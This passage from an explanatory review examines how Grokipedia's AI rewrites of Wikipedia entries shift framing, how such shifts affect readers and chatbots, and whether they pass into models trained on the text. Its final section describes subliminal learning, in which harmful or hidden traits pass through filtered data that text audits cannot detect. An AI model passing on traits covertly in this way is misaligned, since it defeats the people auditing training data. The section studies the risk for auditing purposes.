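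Even this example changes more than the framing. The claim that major outlets have a left-liberal slant is disputed and can be checked, so presenting it as the definition adds to the article's factual content. Grokipedia often changes facts and framing together.

Among the larger studies, the labels for praise in lead sections and the neutrality ratings come closest to measuring framing, because they concern how an entry presents its subject. Neither separates changes in wording from changes in content. If Grok added a list of awards to a politician's lead, the share of sentences with praise might rise even if the rest of the lead stayed the same. The addition could be a framing shift, but it could also correct an omission in Wikipedia's article.

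The steeper line in Koch and Posztos' study is strong evidence that the encyclopedias differ politically, but weaker evidence of biased wording, because an entry with more sentences about a conservative's positions will score as more conservative even if it describes them neutrally. A partial check used lists of partisan phrases. Typical Republican phrases became more common in Grokipedia's Republican biographies, while the change in Democratic biographies was small enough to be chance. This doesn't settle the question, because such phrases can reflect an entry's topics as well as its framing.

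The results about sources show a change in what Grok relied on, which may cause a framing shift but isn't one itself. The similarity scores show only that the text changed.

None of these audits used fact alignment, which would have separated differences in wording from differences in content. With it, an auditor could run the classifier or the judges only on the statements that both entries contain, and label added and omitted facts separately. In the DeWine pair, for example, both versions mention the signing of the law, but only one includes the description of the governor.

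### A comparison with human edits

Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned Russian alternative to Wikipedia, is a comparison case in which people made the changes. It is a fork of Russian Wikipedia, meaning a copy that its new owners edit separately. *Characterizing Knowledge Manipulation in a Russian Wikipedia Fork* (Trokhymovych et al., 2025) compares the two. Triedman and Mantzarlis point out that Grokipedia doesn't use MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, so they could not follow individual edits and editors over time as researchers can on a MediaWiki site.

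A record of edits would make a framing audit much easier. An auditor could see which words someone had replaced or which sentences they had deleted, and when, instead of estimating from embeddings which passages correspond. Edits by the same person could also reveal a pattern that no single entry shows. Coders would still have to judge whether an edit was fair, but they could judge a specific change instead of two long texts that differ in hundreds of ways.

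At launch, Grokipedia published logs of Grok's changes to some entries, but Triedman and Mantzarlis could not collect them. The logs covered only the entries with the notice crediting Wikipedia, which Grok had changed least. The heavily rewritten entries, including most of those on controversial subjects, had no log.

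## Do framing shifts change what readers and later models take from a text?

Koch and Posztos found a rightward shift of about 0.13 in Republican biographies. The shift is easy to detect across hundreds of entries, but its size doesn't show whether reading those biographies changes people's views of the politicians. Readers may also get an entry's framing indirectly, from a chatbot that cites it or a model trained on it. Experiments show that framing can change readers' opinions, though usually only a little. The evidence about later models is less direct.

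### From a laboratory choice to ordinary reading

The best-known result is also one of the largest. In Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), the source of the disease problem, about 150 people answered each version, and the share who preferred the certain programme to the gamble differed by 50 percentage points. To compare this with other experiments, it helps to convert it to Cohen's d:

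d = (average in one group − average in the other) ÷ standard deviation

If preferences follow a bell curve, the 50 points correspond to a d of about 1.4. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

People in that experiment had only one description and two options to go on. In *Real, but Limited*, Amsalem and Zoizner combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions. The effects were small when people saw competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

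Framing can still influence people who encounter competing frames. *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* tested adults and students on two issues, urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people encountered it. For an auditor, this suggests that one persuasive addition to an entry may matter more than several repetitions of a weak point.

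Framing may influence readers most in entries on obscure subjects, though these experiments didn't test encyclopedias. Someone who looks up a dam usually reads only one entry, while readers who look up a famous politician already have opinions and have seen other coverage.

### Wikipedia's history and GPT-4o's

Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested a case much closer to a rewritten encyclopedia. They had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. Each participant read either Wikipedia's summaries or one of three versions by GPT-4o. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data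 to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the summaries were factually accurate.

After each summary, participants gave their opinions on related questions, such as when strikes are appropriate, using a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Summaries read | Average opinion | Cohen's d against Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
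| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved the average 0.1 points to the left, as much as if one reader in ten had moved a full point and the rest had stayed put. This is a tenth of the effect in the disease problem, but it occurred without anyone asking the model to persuade readers.

The result for the default summaries is also the least secure. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. Small samples could explain this, since each version had about 480 readers and three equal groups would have about 160 each, too few to detect such a small difference reliably. But a further analysis, which can weigh the evidence that there is no effect, moderately favoured that conclusion in all three groups.

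The evidence for deliberate framing is stronger. The liberal summaries moved all three groups to the left by similar amounts, while the conservative ones had a significant effect only on conservatives. The gap between readers of the liberal and conservative versions was 0.31 points. GPT-4o wrote both versions, so a general difference between its prose and Wikipedia's can't explain the gap.

The summaries differed in wording, selection and order, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changed readers' minds. It also covered only two events. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests and race riots, also tended to have a liberal framing, but the researchers didn't test how those summaries affected readers. A newer model might lean differently or not at all.

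An auditor could run a similar experiment on a rewrite, giving half the participants the source and the other half the rewrite. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.28, the auditor would need about 200 readers per version, and for d = 0.14 about 800. Testing readers is therefore practical for a few important entries but not for a whole encyclopedia. There is also no established way to convert a text score into an effect on readers. A retention gap of 0.5 might change many readers' opinions of Velm Power or none, depending on which facts the rewrite dropped.

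Many studies of model-written text don't test whether framing shifts affect readers. Alessa and colleagues, for example, measured how often summaries changed in tone. They state that they assume, based on earlier psychology experiments, that a change of framing affects readers.

### When the sentence hides who acted

Grammar alone can change how much people blame someone. In *Subtle Linguistic Cues Influence Perceived Blame and Financial Liability* (2010), Fausey and Boroditsky had participants read about the 2004 Super Bowl performance in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some read that Timberlake "tore the costume", and others read that "the costume ripped". Those who read the first version blamed Timberlake more and set fines 53 per cent higher. The wording made a difference even for people who also watched the video.

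*Officer-Involved* (Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues, 2022) found that American television news uses passives, nouns such as "shooting" and verbs that need no agent more often for police killings than for killings by civilians. In an online experiment, people who read a story written this way were less likely to hold the officer morally responsible or to demand penalties. The effect was stronger when the story didn't report that the victim was armed.

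These experiments are the best evidence that the agency version of the dam entry could matter to readers. They also suggest that an auditor shouldn't judge importance by the number of words changed. Replacing "tore the costume" with "the costume ripped" barely changes a similarity score. By contrast, Feroz and Kunst's milder words in political headlines were a visible change but did not change readers' ratings.

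### Do the effects last, and do warnings help?

Shu and colleagues asked for opinions straight after reading, so their results don't show how long the effect lasts. In *Getting Real* (2011), Lecheler and de Vreese followed 625 people for up to two weeks after they read a framed news story. Some effects lasted that long, mainly among people with moderate knowledge of politics. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when people saw opposing frames some time apart, they usually gave more weight to the most recent one. The effect of reading a slanted entry once may therefore fade or be outweighed by the next article on the subject.

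*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. The tasks included judging emotions and images, so the finding applies only loosely to people who often consult a slanted encyclopedia.

Labels and warnings have been less effective than hoped. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans model-written arguments about public policies. The arguments changed support by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Telling participants that an AI or a human expert had written the text did not significantly change this effect, although almost all of them believed the label.

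In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2025), participants wrote short texts with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side, and their own opinions moved towards that side. Warning them specifically about the bias beforehand, or telling them about it afterwards, didn't prevent this. Writing with a tool is different from reading an entry, and neither experiment tested the most useful kind of warning, one that shows the reader which sentence changed and how it was worded before.

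### How often chatbots cite Grokipedia

Many people who never open Grokipedia may still encounter its text through a chatbot. The most widely repeated figure, about 356,000 citations by AI systems, comes from *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (Law, 2026), an analysis published on 3 March by Ahrefs, which sells tools for tracking search traffic.

| Ahrefs estimate | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Pages found | 3,725,102 | 737,930 |
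| Monthly page views from search | 2.1 billion | 1.3 million |
| Citations by AI systems | 24,914,778 | 356,200 |
| Citations per page | 6.69 | 0.48 |

AI systems cited Wikipedia 70 times as often as Grokipedia, but Wikipedia had about 1,600 times as many views from search. Relative to search views, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Most of Grokipedia's citations came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode.

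The count covers only the prompts and answers in Ahrefs' own database, not everything users saw. The figures per page are also rough, because Ahrefs had found only some of Grokipedia's pages. DiResta and Robertson report that the site listed more than 6 million entries by August.

The March figure may also overstate Grokipedia's current influence. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Continues To Drop in Search Visibility And AI Search Visibility* (2026) shows that the site's visibility surged and then fell sharply, first in Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode and later in ChatGPT. An August update reported further drops.

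Storyboard18 quotes Jim Yu, head of the analytics firm BrightEdge, as saying that the systems cite Grokipedia mostly for uncontroversial questions, such as definitions. A framing shift is less likely to matter in those answers than in an answer about a disputed event.

But some citations concern disputed subjects. In January 2026, the *Guardian* asked GPT-5.2 more than a dozen questions, and the answers cited Grokipedia nine times. According to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*, which republished the story, the citations appeared in answers about more obscure topics. One answer cited Grokipedia for stronger claims about the Iranian government's links to the telecoms company MTN-Irancell than Wikipedia makes, including a link to the supreme leader's office.

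This example shows Grokipedia's content reaching a chatbot's users, but it is weaker evidence about framing, because a link to the supreme leader's office is an additional factual claim. A citation alone is weaker evidence still, since a model may take a date from an entry and ignore its tone. A direct test would ask a chatbot the same question twice, once with Wikipedia's entry as its source and once with Grokipedia's, and compare the framing of the answers.

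Grokipedia is only one of many model-written sources. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search tools and ran the cited pages through an AI-text detector. Of the 19,154 pages they could analyse, the detector classified about 16 per cent as AI-generated. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT.

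The true share is probably higher, because the detector missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites known for publishing AI-generated text. Allaham and Diakopoulos's results show that AI search tools regularly build answers on text that another model has written, though the study did not measure whether the pages were slanted.

In *AI–AI bias*, language models consistently chose items described by other language models more often than items described by people. The study didn't test encyclopedias, but if the pattern extends to search, a model choosing between two accounts of the dam might pick the rewritten one for its style.

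### Headlines that change a model's judgement

Framing can affect a model's own judgements as well as the text it passes on. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, published in November 2026, Zhou and Zhang wrote five headlines for each of 30 real and 30 invented events. One headline was neutral, and the others used a negative verb, emotional wording with an approximate number, a positive angle or the passive voice. Four Chinese models, DeepSeek, MiMo, Dots and LongCat, rated how severe each event was and how misleading each headline was, on scales from 1 to 5.

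Compared with the neutral headline, the emotional one raised severity ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, depending on the model, and the positive one lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52.

The models rated the negative, emotional and positive headlines as more misleading than the neutral one, but all four rated the passive headline as the least misleading of the five. A model that screens texts for bias in this way could approve a sentence because it no longer assigns responsibility to anyone.

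Adding the article's text to the headline reduced the effect on severity by 54 to 80 per cent, depending on the model. If those reductions apply to the emotional headlines, a shift of about 0.16 to 0.35 points remained. This is a good reason for a chatbot to retrieve the whole entry instead of only a search snippet. Retrieving the whole entry may help less with a rewritten encyclopedia, because the rest of the entry may share the framing of its opening.

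The emotional headlines also gave less exact numbers, so they differed in more than wording. In 29 pairs of real headlines, the manipulative one raised severity ratings by only 0.19 to 0.54 points. Zhou and Zhang caution that their averages don't account for repeated ratings of the same event, so the uncertainty is unclear. Twenty people rated some of the same headlines and also found the negative ones more misleading, but the group was too small to show whether models are more easily influenced than people.

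### Rewriting the corpus

On 21 June 2025, Elon Musk posted on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors, and then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained too much garbage. Grokipedia launched four months later. Musk was stating an intention, and his post isn't evidence that xAI has trained a model on the encyclopedia.

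Rewriting training text with a language model is common and usually has no political purpose. In *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model paraphrase web pages in several styles, including one resembling Wikipedia, and trained new models on a mixture of the originals and the paraphrases. This made training about three times as fast. Moonshot's technical report on its Kimi K2 model (2025) describes a similar approach. In one test, a model trained on ten different rephrasings of each text answered 28.9 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8 per cent for a model trained on the same text ten times.

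Moonshot also checked that each rephrased passage agreed in meaning with its source. That should catch many factual errors, but such a check can easily miss a change from "spent" to "invested". Varying the style doesn't solve the problem either. If the rephrasing model tends to turn "may" into "is", as models often do with scientific findings, ten paraphrases are likely to repeat the exaggeration rather than average it out.

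*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* argues that accounts of history will become more alike as models' outputs are used to train later models. In a Lawfare discussion of Grokipedia, DiResta asked whether its text is entering training data. Both concerns are plausible, but neither source tests what a model learns from such text.

The closest direct test is *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). Feng, Park and colleagues further trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning or right-leaning news and social media posts. The models' answers to a political questionnaire generally moved towards the side they had been trained on. The training also affected which posts they classified as hate speech and which claims they classified as misinformation.

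This result shows that political slant can pass into a model, but not that fact-preserving edits alone can have this effect, because partisan texts differ in their topics and facts as well as their framing. To test whether such edits are enough, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on encyclopedias with identical facts and different framing, then ask both copies the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment at the scale of an encyclopedia. The training data would also need to include ordinary text, because a model trained on the whole web would see many competing accounts of the same subjects.

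### Traits that leave no trace in the text

A model could learn something from a text that even a perfect audit of it might miss. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any output that contained anything except numbers in the required format, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Training on numbers from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

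Harmful behaviour was passed on in the same way. The researchers took number lists from a model that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for the untrained model.

The trait passes mainly when both models start from the same or very similar parameters. It usually didn't pass when the researchers used different base models. It also didn't pass when they only showed a model the numbers in a prompt, so the effect depends on training.

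A simplified calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose that acquiring the trait changes the first model's parameters by a small amount Δ₁. Its outputs then differ from the original's by about JΔ₁, where J describes how outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. If the copy takes one small training step of size η to imitate those outputs, its own parameters change by Δ₂ = ηJᵀJΔ₁, and

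Δ₂ · Δ₁ = η|JΔ₁|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the copy never moves away from the first model and usually moves towards it, whatever the outputs are about. If the two models start from different parameters, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the argument no longer holds.

The effect is also fragile. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025), Schrodi and colleagues found that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

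For reference text, the risk would be greatest if a company had a model rewrite an encyclopedia and then continued training a close relative of that model on the result. Another company's model, or a new one the same company trained from scratch, would be less exposed because it would start from different parameters. Cloud and colleagues trained on data from a single model, but an encyclopedia would normally be a small part of a much larger training mixture, so it isn't clear that the effect would survive.

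Nobody has shown that Grokipedia, or any other encyclopedia, transmits a trait this way. But the experiment shows that even careful reading of a text can't rule out every effect of training on it. To look for such effects, an auditor would have to compare the behaviour of two otherwise identical models, one trained on the rewrite and the other on the source.
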